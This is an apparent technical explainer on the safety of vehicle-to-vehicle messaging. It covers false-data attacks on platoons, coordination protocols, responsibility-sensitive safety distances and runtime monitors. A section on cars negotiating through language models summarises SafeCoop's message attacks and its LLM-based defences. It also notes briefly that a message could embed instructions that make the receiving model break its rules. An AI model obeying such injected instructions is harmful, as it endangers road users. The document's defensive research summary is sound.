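A false acceleration value can bring a follower too close even if its radar works. Suppose the car ahead drives at a steady speed but reports that it is accelerating at 2 m/s². The follower speeds up until the radar terms in its controller cancel the false value. With the gains from Vegamoor's braking simulation, it settles 1 m too close. With Ploeg's controller and the gain of 0.2, it would settle 10 m too close. At 60 km/h and a time gap of 0.5 seconds, the gap is only 8.3 m, so the follower would hit the car ahead after six or seven seconds. Responding gently to gap errors makes the ride smoother, but it also lets a false message bring the follower closer.

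This particular lie is easy to detect, because a car that really accelerated at 2 m/s² for five seconds would be 36 km/h faster. The follower can also have a separate collision-avoidance mode. In *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, the car brakes as hard as it can once the gap falls below a safe value.

A car that brakes hard while reporting a steady speed is harder to protect against. The follower has as little warning as it would after losing the link, but it has had no reason to widen the gap. An attacker directly ahead would be hit, which may deter some attackers. In platoons where cars also use the lead car's data, an attacker at the front can mislead cars much farther back. Segata and colleagues simulate one such controller, which gives the lead car's acceleration as much weight as that of the car directly ahead. Cars at the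 back may not be able to see the lead car, in which case they cannot check its reports by radar.

False distances are dangerous if the controller accepts them in place of radar measurements. In a simulation in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), false messages placed the three cars ahead of the fifth car 80 m farther away than they were. The fifth car accelerated and hit the fourth 53 seconds after the attack began. In another run, the false messages put the speeds of the cars ahead at a tenth of their true values. The fifth car slowed sharply, and the car behind it reached the same point on the road 3.87 seconds late. Radar measures both distance and relative speed, so a car can avoid these attacks by using the radio only for what radar measures badly.

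*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) measured how much extra acceleration false data on one link in the middle of a platoon caused in the affected car and the three cars behind it. With an ordinary controller, the disturbance never grew as it passed down the platoon, but the last car still had 99% as much extra acceleration as the affected car. With a controller that estimated the false part of the data and subtracted it, the last car had 24% as much as the affected car, whose own error was also far smaller. These figures come from a simulation of one slowly varying attack.

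### Dismantling a platoon

When a car detects false data, the platoon has to open its gaps before the cars can stop relying on messages. Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, in *Physics Joins AI*, simulated a procedure for this with four cars at 100 km/h:

1. A car that detects a false message from a platoon member warns the others and starts using its radar.
2. The cars stay in a gap-opening mode and gradually drop back from about 15 m to about 35 m.
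3. Each car changes to ACC with a time gap of 1.2 seconds once it has enough distance.

In the plotted example, this took about 23 seconds. Detection was much faster, usually on the first false message and at most about half a second after the false data began. The detector combined a learned classifier with checks on whether each message was physically consistent with the one before.

They ran each type of false data 100 times with and without this defense.

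| False data | Collisions without defense | Collisions with defense |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen position, random position or false stop | Every run | None |
| Position with a random offset, or false speed | None | None |
| Data replayed from another car | Some runs | Fewer, but not zero |

Zero collisions in 100 runs is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to 3%. Replayed data was the hardest to detect, as in the earlier platoon tests.

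The lead car's speed varied only between 95 and 105 km/h in these runs, with accelerations of less than 1 m/s². The cars had 23 seconds to separate, and nothing ahead forced them to brake hard in that time. Opening the gaps faster would shorten the time the cars spend close together without a radio link, but the cars at the back would then have to slow down more sharply in front of any traffic behind them.

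## Agreeing on who goes first

The waiting car at the junction could ask the hidden car to slow down and let it turn first. A car merging or changing lanes may also need another car to open a gap. In each case one car acts because it expects the other to do its part, and a lost message can leave them with different ideas of what they agreed. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that adding more confirmations does not remove this risk.

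### The two-generals problem

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) introduced the problem, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes it in full. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

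General A sends General B a message proposing that they attack at dawn. A can't tell whether the message arrived, so A won't attack without an acknowledgment. B receives the message and acknowledges it. But B knows that A won't attack unless the acknowledgment arrives, so B needs confirmation that it did. A would then have to acknowledge the acknowledgment, and wouldn't know whether that message arrived.

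Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough. Suppose a protocol ensures that the generals attack together or not at all, and that they attack after a certain number of messages have arrived. The general who sent the last message doesn't know whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack without it too, so the last message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message until none is left. The generals would then have to attack without any messages, which is impossible because B would not know the plan.

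The proof applies even when every messenger gets through, because the generals have to allow for the possibility that one did not. As a result, according to *Common knowledge revisited*, a protocol that never lets one general attack alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes the generals' problem as the first in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

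### Only one car has to go

In the two generals problem, both sides have to act, but at the junction only one car has to go. The only dangerous outcome is that both go. If both wait, they lose a few seconds. The cars can therefore use a protocol in which one car first commits to waiting, without needing to know whether the other received its promise.

Call the waiting car A and the hidden car B.

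1. A sends a numbered request to cross within the next 8 seconds.
2. If B can keep clear for that long, it starts to slow down and sends a grant with the same number.
3. A turns only if it has the grant and enough time left to finish.
4. Once A is out of the way, it sends a release, and B can speed up again. If no release arrives, B keeps clear until the grant expires.

Suppose B is 200 m from the junction at 100 km/h and would reach it in 7.2 seconds. If it brakes gently at 1.5 m/s², then after 8 seconds it is still 26 m away and traveling at 57 km/h. It can still just stop before the junction if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². Letting A go first delays B by about 3 seconds, including the time it takes to regain its speed.

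| What goes wrong | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| The request does not arrive | Waits and asks again | Drives on as usual |
| The grant does not arrive | Waits and asks again | Slows down for nothing |
| The grant arrives too late | Lets it lapse and asks again | Slows down for nothing |
| The release does not arrive | Has already crossed | Keeps clear until the grant expires |

None of these failures puts both cars in the crossing at once. If A never gets a grant, it can creep forward as it would with its radio off.

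A grant is too late if A can no longer finish the turn before the grant expires. If the turn takes 5 seconds, A has to start within the first 3 seconds of the grant. If the grant gives its expiry as a time of day and A's clock is half a second slow, A could still be in B's lane half a second after the grant expires by B's clock. A therefore has to finish early by at least the largest possible difference between their clocks. Satellite signals normally keep that difference tiny, but after an hour without them, a quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million would be off by 72 milliseconds.

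The cars can also manage without a shared clock. A counts 8 seconds from when it sent the request, and B counts 8 seconds from when it received it. A always sends the request before B receives it, so A's count ends first. A uses the number in the grant to identify which request to count from.

### When the granted car gets stuck

An expiry time creates a danger, because A may break down in the middle of the junction and still be there when the time runs out. Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller (2019), in *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems*, removed the timer from an earlier protocol for this reason. In their version, a grant lasts until the car that holds it sends a release. The other cars also calculate from its reported position whether it has left the junction, so a lost release does not block them forever. In the example above, B should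 check that the junction is clear before entering, even after the expiry, which is why it slows down enough to stop.

Casimiro and colleagues also deal with junctions where several cars have priority over A. A cloud service regularly lists every vehicle that has priority and could reach the junction in time, and A needs a grant from each. If the list is out of date, or a vehicle on it is out of radio range, A is not allowed to request grants. Cars discard any message that takes longer than a fixed limit to arrive. The researchers prove that the protocol remains safe however long messages go missing. It also guarantees that cars eventually get across, but only while messages arrive on time. In simulated left turns, it reduced the number of dangerous situations and collisions.

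The proof assumes that every vehicle takes part. A car without V2V is not on the list, so A could hold every grant it needs and still turn into that car's path.

### Broken promises

The protocol also assumes that B will give way after sending a grant. If B instead drives on at 100 km/h, A cannot detect this until B emerges from behind the truck, 1.8 seconds from the junction. B's signature on the grant may help to settle who was at fault, but it does not prevent the crash. A could guard against this by creeping forward despite the grant, though it would then save little time. An attacker could also send a grant for a car that does not exist while a real car without V2V approaches. If A is malicious, it could hold up traffic by repeatedly asking to go first, so B should limit how often it gives way to the same car.

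An honest B may have to break its promise in an emergency, for example if its brakes fail. It can send a cancellation, but A may not receive it or may already be turning. B must therefore treat the grant as valid until A confirms that it has not started turning and will not. Without that confirmation, B must keep trying to stop. If it physically can't, no message can guarantee that A stays out of its way. B can, however, refuse any request that would leave it too little room to stop with normal brakes.

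### Agreement when some participants lie

Gray's generals are honest but have unreliable messengers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers reliable messengers and generals who may be traitors. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

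With three generals, a single traitor can make agreement impossible. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, and lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Either lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey the order it receives. A disloyal commander can therefore send one to attack and the other to retreat.

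A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander said, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct reports out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. In general, tolerating *f* traitors requires at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that the limit is the same if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, so it would also apply to cars that only had to agree on a rough time slot.

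Signatures remove the limit because a lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order, and if the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number. Cars already sign their messages, but V2V doesn't guarantee the proof's other two conditions, that every message between honest participants arrives and that a receiver can detect when one is missing. Even with those guarantees, if a faulty sensor reports that an occupied lane is empty, the algorithm only ensures that all the cars use the same wrong report.

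Voting is of little use at a junction anyway, because there are usually only two or three cars. Two cars that disagree have no majority. With three, two could vote that A should go first, but that does not help A if the third car, B, has not agreed to slow down. A needs a promise from every car whose path it will cross. Voting is also vulnerable to an attacker who can sign as several cars. Twenty false identities count as 20 traitors, so under the 3*f* + 1 rule the group would need at least 41 honest cars to reach agreement despite them.

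### Reserving space at an intersection

A roadside computer can decide which car goes first, so the cars do not have to agree among themselves. Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed such a system in 2008, and *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) describes its protocol. An approaching car asks the computer, called the intersection manager, to reserve the space it needs at the time it expects to cross. The manager confirms the reservation if no other car has already reserved that space for that time, and otherwise rejects it, so the first car to ask gets the slot. After a rejection, the manager also turns down requests from cars farther back in the same lane, so that a car cannot reserve a crossing while it is stuck behind one that has no reservation.

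*Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020) distinguishes systems by what a car reserves. The simplest reserves the whole intersection for one car at a time. In others, a car reserves only some tiles of the intersection, or only the points where paths cross, so several cars can use it at once. In the most flexible kind, cars may take any path, even through lanes meant for oncoming traffic, as long as they do not collide.

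A reservation works like a grant from every other car. If the confirmation does not arrive, the car stops at the line and the slot goes unused. Changing a reservation is riskier because, in the 2014 protocol, the manager deletes a car's existing reservation when the car sends a new request. The car therefore has to treat its old slot as gone as soon as it asks for another. If it kept the old slot while waiting for a reply, and a rejection was lost in transit, it could enter at a time the manager had since given to another car.

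Dresner and Stone's simulations showed far shorter delays than with traffic lights, according to *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), but they assumed balanced traffic in which every vehicle was autonomous. If 30% of cars can make reservations and four cars are near the intersection, the chance that all four can is 0.8%. At 90%, it is only 66%. Mixed traffic therefore needs signals for vehicles that can't make reservations, and it loses much of the advantage because signals separate groups of vehicles rather than individual ones. A later version auctions the reservations so that drivers in a hurry can get through sooner, which raises the question of whether the right to go first should be for sale.

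### Protocols for lane changes and merges

Away from equipped intersections, cars have to negotiate directly with each other, though special vehicles do not negotiate. SAE's Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service defines a request and response for this, but makers have not yet settled much of what the messages commit a car to. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022) explains that one refusal ends the negotiation and that the maneuver starts only if every participant accepts. A participant can cancel partway through, for example because of a flat tire. The maneuver is complete when every participant has reported finishing its part.

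*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) describes an implementation in which a car repeats its request every 100 milliseconds and gives up after a second without a reply. An attempt to coordinate can fail during negotiation or during the maneuver. Negotiation may fail because messages do not arrive or because the other car is already coordinating with a different car.

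If 10% of messages are lost, in bursts of five, as in the earlier example, ten requests sent in one second all fail about once in 75 attempts. If the losses were independent, all ten would fail about once in ten billion attempts. The simulations in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* allow only half a second for negotiation, which leaves time for five requests at the same rate. With the same bursts, all five would fail about once in 24 attempts. These failures are harmless as long as the car stays in its lane until it gets an answer.

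In that study, each negotiated lane change may last up to 8 seconds from the first request, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 267 m. To prevent interference, no car may start another within 400 m of one in progress, so the simulated 5 km highway has room for about 12 at a time. A real highway with heavy traffic might need far more.

The share of equipped cars matters here too. A lane change that needs cooperation from the cars at both ends of the gap involves three cars. If 30% of cars have V2V, all three will have it only 2.7% of the time, compared with 9% for a pair.

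Evidence from road tests is limited. *AutoMCM* (2021) mentions field experiments with coordinated lane changes but notes that few researchers had measured how network delay and lost messages affect passengers' comfort. If a negotiation keeps failing, a car could repeatedly slow down and speed up, which would be uncomfortable even if it never put anyone in danger.

### Negotiating in plain language

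Some researchers want cars to negotiate in ordinary sentences, which a language model in each car would write and interpret. Cars from makers that have never agreed on a maneuver format could then coordinate, and a car could describe a situation that no standard message covers. People could also read the exchange afterward.

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, tested how such a system copes with attacks. They simulated 32 dangerous traffic situations with four connected cars, each driven by a language model. Every car shared a description of the scene, the objects it had detected, its goal and its intentions, along with its position, speed and heading as numbers. The researchers attacked the messages in four ways:

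- blocking some or all of them
- delaying them or replaying old ones
- changing their content
- inventing extra cars to back up a false message

The defense uses three language-model programs. One checks the message for harmful or malicious content, another compares it with what the receiving car's sensors detect, and the third compares it with other cars' messages and the sender's previous ones. Each gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the car ignores a sender whose average score is above 2.5.

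The driving score in the table combines how much of its route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations. A perfect score is 100. The F1 scores measure how accurately a method detects bad senders or links.

| Condition | Driving score, no defense | Driving score, with defense | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| No communication | 34.7 | Not reported | Not reported |
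| Blocked messages | 39.6 | Not tested | 0.51 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.3 | 46.3 | 0.33 |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 | 0.62 |
| False content and invented cars | 35.1 | 52.6 | 0.67 |

False content made the cars do worse than if they had not communicated, mainly because they completed only 43% of their routes on average, compared with 72% when messages were true. It hardly increased collisions with other vehicles. But cars whose messages were blocked hit other vehicles more often than cars that never communicated, with a collision measure of 1.49 compared with 1.04. A plausible reason is that they drove as if they would be told about hazards. Replayed messages were the hardest to detect, as they were for the platoon detectors.

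The defense is also slow. The language models that Gao and colleagues tried took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds to check messages, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 20 to 86 m. The paper puts the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator paused until the models had answered, so the driving scores do not reflect this delay. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was among the fastest but had an F1 score of only 0.14. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.75, and took 0.74 seconds. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well be faster and more accurate.

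Plain language also brings back the problem of cars interpreting the same message differently. "A vehicle approaching from the left" is wrong for a receiver facing the other way. SafeCoop has a language model turn the phrase into an object, a distance and an angle, converts those to the receiver's position, and writes a new sentence. The cars therefore still depend on a numerical format, and a model can make an error each time it translates into or out of that format. "I'll let you go first" is harder to convert because it doesn't specify how long the offer lasts or what happens if the other car stalls.

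A sentence can also contain instructions, so an attacker might write a message that causes the receiving model to violate its rules. This is not possible with a field that can hold only a speed.

Language models can fail to agree on who goes first even when they are honest. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a car turning left and a car going straight may each expect the other to yield and stick to its first plan. In the CoLMIN system, the models propose several joint plans at once. An evaluator scores each plan for safety, progress and the cars' willingness to follow it, and the models get feedback before trying again. The negotiation ends once a plan scores at least 0.85. If none does after three rounds, the system uses the best plan so far.

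They compared it in simulation with CoLMDriver, an earlier system that negotiates over one plan at a time, and with TCP, which drives each car without negotiation. The table gives the share of tasks that cars completed without penalty when pedestrians and cyclists were present.

| System | Crossing | Merging | Changing lanes | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLMIN | 53% | 85% | 63% | 67% |
| CoLMDriver | 44% | 85% | 50% | 63% |
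| TCP | 44% | 65% | 13% | 48% |

Negotiation clearly helped, but the advantage over CoLMDriver is small. All the lane-change rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that a single run could account for the 13-point difference there. A third of all tasks still ended in a collision or an unfinished route.

Taking the best plan after three rounds avoids an endless discussion, but over a real radio link one car might receive that plan and the other might not. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* lists aligned timing and safety checks among the things language-based systems still need before deployment. One way to provide them would be for the models to discuss a plan in words and the cars to then commit to it with a numbered grant that gives the place and time limit. A misunderstanding could still lead to a bad proposal, but ordinary software in B could reject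 any grant that B has no room to honor, and A would stay put until it received a grant.

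## Driving safely when messages are missing or wrong

If a car sends a request to go first and gets no answer, it waits. Most messages are not answers to a request, so a car also needs a rule for how much they may change its driving. The usual rule is that a message may make a car drive more cautiously at once, but may make it drive less cautiously only if the car's own sensors confirm the message or if acting on it would do no harm even if it were wrong.

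| Message | The car's own sensors | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ahead | Cannot see the place yet | Slows gently |
| Hazard ahead | Detect the hazard | Brakes as hard as necessary |
| Hazard ahead | See that the road is clear | Returns to normal speed |
| Road is clear | Cannot see the place | Drives as if its radio were off |
| Road is clear | See that the road is clear | Proceeds |

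Häfner described something similar as normal practice in 2023. No automated maneuver relied only on status messages or warnings, because cars checked them against their other sensors.

Checking messages against sensors helps because the two usually fail for different reasons. If each is wrong in one case in 10,000 and the errors are independent, both are wrong in only one case in 100 million. The errors are no longer independent if an attacker targets both, which can happen. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) notes that researchers have also demonstrated attacks on radar, lidar and cameras.

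Traffic signal timing messages can be wrong without doing harm. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a car on a road with four signals, where roadside units relayed the timing of all four along the road. When the signals were badly timed for the car, it used the data to adjust its speed and stopped once on average, compared with 1.9 times without the data. A car that uses timing data this way can still check each light with its cameras before it crosses, so wrong data would cause little more than an extra stop.

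The rule does not fit negotiated maneuvers, because no sensor can confirm another car's promise to keep clear.

### What a false warning can do

Extra caution can also be dangerous. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h receives a false warning and brakes at 8 m/s². A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of 42 m to avoid a collision, and many drivers keep less. If the car slows at only 2 m/s², a driver behind who reacts after the same 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² comes only about 5 m closer.

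The usual remedy is therefore to limit the car's reaction until its sensors confirm the hazard. This also makes the system easier to certify. The car industry grades safety functions by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest). According to Autotalks' *Functional Safety for V2X use cases* (2021), guarding against false V2X warnings would require a level above B unless the designer limits how hard a warning can make the car brake.

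Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, worked out such a limit for highway driving. They added a cautious state between normal driving and the emergency fallback. A warning can put the car into the cautious state, but only its own sensors can trigger the fallback.

Suppose the car is traveling at 130 km/h, its sensors detect hazards at 150 m, and its cautious speed is 100 km/h. Braking at a comfortable 2 m/s², it needs 133 m to slow down, so it starts when the reported hazard is 283 m away. If the hazard is real, the car is 5.4 seconds away when its sensors detect it, instead of 4.2 seconds, and can stop by braking at 2.6 m/s² instead of 4.3 m/s². If the warning is false, the car detects a clear road at 150 m and speeds up again at the same rate, losing about a second in total.

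Hasan and colleagues argue that the car is at least as safe as one without a radio, even when a report is missing or wrong. If no report arrives, the car drives as it would without a radio. If the hazard is nearer than reported, the car has slowed only partly, or not at all, by the time its sensors detect the hazard. If the hazard is farther away than reported, the car may speed up again too soon, but it never exceeds its normal speed.

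The design has a weakness on roads with a blocked view. It treats a failure to detect the hazard within 150 m as evidence that there isn't one, but a truck or a bend may be hiding it. The car would then speed up toward a real hazard. This would be no worse than having no warning, but the warning wouldn't help where it would be most useful. It would be better for the car to stay cautious until it can see the reported place.

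Limiting the reaction also gives up much of the benefit of a true warning. Suppose a car at 90 km/h receives a warning two seconds before its own sensors detect the danger. It would stop in 39 m if it braked at 8 m/s² immediately, and in 89 m if it waited for its sensors. Slowing at 2 m/s² for those two seconds and then braking at 8 m/s² would shorten the stopping distance from 89 m to 74 m, less than a third of the reduction possible with immediate hard braking.

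A missing warning can realistically delay braking by two seconds. Wu and colleagues simulated a line of vehicles in which the first braked hard, out of sight of the third. When the second vehicle relayed the warning, the third braked 1.5 seconds after the first and never crashed in ten runs. Without the relay, the third vehicle had to wait for visual evidence, braked after 3.5 seconds and crashed in seven of ten runs.

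A car could brake harder on an unconfirmed warning if its rear sensors show that nothing is close behind. A false warning would then do little harm beyond jolting the passengers.

False warnings can also block traffic, for example if an attacker keeps reporting nonexistent cars behind the truck. To avoid waiting indefinitely, the car can start to creep forward if no sensor has confirmed the reported traffic after, say, 20 seconds. It would do the same with its radio off, so this is no more dangerous than driving without V2V.

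### How much distance a faster response saves

How hard a car can safely brake depends on how far behind it the next car is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calculates the distance a car should keep. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that software can check.

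For two cars in the same lane, RSS assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes less hard than the front car. The rear car avoids a collision if the distance between them is at least

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)²/(2*b*<sub>min</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>max</sub>).

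Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time and *a* is the rear car's acceleration. The rear car brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder, and the front car at no more than *b*<sub>max</sub>. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

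Suppose both cars are traveling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), *a* is 2 m/s², *b*<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and *b*<sub>max</sub> is 8 m/s². With a response time of one second, the distance is 25 + 1 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 m. If a radio message cuts the response time to 0.2 seconds, the distance is 5 + 0.04 + 80.6 − 39.1, or about 47 m.

| Response time | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 78 m |
| 0.5 s | 58 m |
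| 0.2 s | 47 m |
| 0 s | 39 m |

The saving of 31 m depends on how slowly the car responds without the radio. If its own sensors and software can respond in half a second, the radio shortens the gap by only 12 m. Even with an instant response, the car would still need a 39 m gap, because the formula allows for a front car that brakes twice as hard as the rear one.

A car that relies on the radio link to follow at 47 m may be too close if the link fails and its response time returns to one second. In the worst case that RSS allows for, it would hit the car ahead, already stopped, at 57 km/h. In a milder case, where it held its speed for a second and then braked as hard as the car ahead, it would need a gap of only 25 m to avoid a crash.

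A lost message would also cause fairly hard braking even when no one ahead is braking. As soon as the response time goes back up, the required distance jumps from 47 m to 78 m. Once the response time has passed, RSS requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is long enough. A car that always keeps 78 m avoids this, and the radio still helps it brake earlier and more gently.

The choice of *b*<sub>max</sub> matters as much as the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an unlimited value would make a car treat every car ahead as stationary. In this example, the car would then need a gap of 117 m at a one-second response time, which would rule out normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what one driver may assume about another. Cars could also broadcast their braking ability, but a false value would then shorten the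 gap, just as a false response time would.

### Driving past places the car cannot see

A car can stay safe by slowing down where something blocks its view. Suppose a wall hides a side road until the car is 20 m from where the roads cross. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop within those 20 m only if its speed *v* satisfies 0.5*v* + *v*²/8 ≤ 20. The highest such speed is 10.8 m/s, or about 39 km/h.

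| Distance the car can see | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 26 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h |
| 100 m | 95 km/h |

The car could stay at 60 km/h if it receives a message that the side road is empty. If the message is wrong and another car is blocking the crossing, the car will still be going at 49 km/h when it gets there. Slowing from 60 to 39 km/h and speeding up again adds only about a second, assuming it does both at 2 m/s², so the time saved by not slowing doesn't justify the risk of a crash.

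The truck junction is harder because the hidden car is moving. If the waiting car assumed that hidden traffic could be moving at any speed, it could never turn. RSS therefore lets a car assume that hidden vehicles do not exceed a reasonable speed for the road. If that speed is 100 km/h and the turn takes 5 seconds, the waiting car needs to see 139 m of clear road. It can see only 50 m past the truck, so it has to creep forward until it can see that far.

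Receiving no message gives a car little reason to turn sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a car is approaching behind the truck, 30% of cars have V2V, and every message gets through. Silence then lowers the chance only to 15%. If 90% of cars had V2V, the chance would still be 2.4%, or one turn in 41.

Wu and colleagues also simulated two vehicles on crossing paths. When both had V2V, the later one gave way in all ten runs and they never came closer than 12.7 m. When only one or neither had V2V, the results were the same in both cases, and the vehicles came within 5.6 m of each other on average and touched in two of ten runs.

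The waiting car needs a message confirming that the hidden stretch of road has been checked and is empty. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) stresses the difference between having no information about an area and knowing that the area is free. A roadside sensor could broadcast the exact area it can see, with any blind spots, ten times a second. If the messages stopped, the waiting car would detect the loss within a fraction of a second and go back to creeping. The car would still have to trust the sensor, so the asymmetric rule would not allow it to turn based on that message alone. However, a road authority can test a fixed sensor at a known junction far more thoroughly than a carmaker can test every car that might pass.

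### Monitors and backup controllers

The simplest protection against missing messages is an age limit on the last message received. In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the software stopped relying on a brake warning after 0.3 seconds, on a crossing car's position after 0.5 seconds and on signal timing after one second. They ran 50 scenarios with communication faults and compared each with an identical run in which the car had correct information. Only seven faults made the car break a safety rule that it kept in the comparison run. Most missing or late messages did no harm, because the software detected or tolerated them. Recent messages with wrong content were more likely to change how the car drove.

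The researchers then searched for worse versions of the other 43 scenarios by varying details such as the timing of the fault and the speed of the vehicles. The number of failures rose from 7 to 32. In one scenario, the car kept receiving a green signal after the light had turned red. This was harmless in the original version because the car had already decided to stop. When the researchers changed the timing so that the error was present while the car was deciding, it drove through the red light. Random faults would seldom hit such a moment, but an attacker could aim for it. The search used a simplified simulator and simple driving rules, so the counts are weak evidence of how often real cars would fail.

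A designer can protect against messages with wrong content by adding a runtime monitor, a program that checks the car's planned actions while it drives. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller drives most of the time and a simple one is ready to take over. Engineers can prove that the simple controller is always safe under stated assumptions, but they cannot prove this for the complex one. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to take the car into a situation that the simple one cannot handle.

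The monitor has to hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent a crash. Suppose the simple controller uses only onboard sensors and responds in half a second, and therefore needs a 58 m gap in the RSS example. If the complex controller has used the radio to close the gap to 47 m, handing over might not prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore keep the car at least 58 m back at all times, even if the radio would allow a shorter gap. Platoons drive much closer together, so they cannot use a monitor this strict.

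*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models RSS mathematically, including a car's control choices and continuous motion, and uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car following the rules for its direction of travel does not collide. The proof also applies to code generated from the model. Monitors derived from the model check whether simulated cars behave as it assumes.

A proof of this kind holds only while its assumptions are true. If the car ahead brakes harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>, or the measured gap is wrong, the following car can still crash. A monitor that relies on the same false message as the planner will also approve a dangerous plan, so it should use the car's own sensors for anything they can detect.

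A monitor can also intervene too often. In 112 simulated scenes, mostly of ordinary traffic, Wu and colleagues found 60 in which the car made at least one decision based on wrong information. This led to a safety failure in only one of them. If the monitor handed over control whenever a message was inaccurate, the backup controller would be driving much of the time. The monitor should intervene only when the error could make the planned action unsafe.

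### What safety standards ask for

Several standards apply to a car that acts on messages, and each covers a different cause of failure.

| Standard | What it covers | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The waiting car's radio unit corrupts a position |
| ISO 21448 | Systems that work as designed but cannot cope with the situation | Tall buildings give the hidden car a wrong satellite position |
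| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life | An insider invents a car |
| UN Regulation 155 | Government approval of a maker's cybersecurity | The maker must show how it manages the risk of false messages |
| UL 4600 | The overall argument that an autonomous vehicle is safe | The maker must justify relying on messages at all |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, manufacturers identify possible attacks and rate how feasible and harmful each would be. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity management a condition for selling new models in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it, but not in the US. Its list of threats includes forged V2X messages and Sybil attacks. Its countermeasures include checking that messages are authentic and unaltered, but a correctly signed false message would pass that check.

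UL 4600 requires a safety case, which Koopman (2024), a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, defines as a structured argument backed by evidence. For a car that relies on messages, that evidence would be hard to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. If a car relied on one unconfirmed message an hour, and one wrong message in a hundred killed someone, meeting that target would require that no more than one message in ten million be wrong, even if nothing else ever caused a death. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30 million such messages without an error. Even then, the test would provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

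The existing standards also fit poorly with functions that cars from several makers perform together. A carmaker can test its own sensors but can't control how another company built the car that sends a message. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) proposed guidelines for such functions and suggested extending existing standards. *S2V2X* treats the radio as one more sensor and gives it its own safety requirements, following ISO 26262.

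The 2025 report from 5GAA lists what a receiver would need to know before using another car's data in a safety function, including the safety level the equipment was designed to meet, the limits of its sensors and whether they are working properly. The receiver should also know whether the sender would use the data for its own driving. For example, a sensor built for adaptive cruise control may have blind spots at the sides that don't matter for following a car but make its data unsuitable for lane keeping. Approval authorities could certify the facts that don't change, and cars could send them once, before cooperating. Today's status and detected-object messages have no fields for the health of the components. 5GAA wrote that nobody had yet investigated these trust requirements thoroughly.

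### What robotaxis do today

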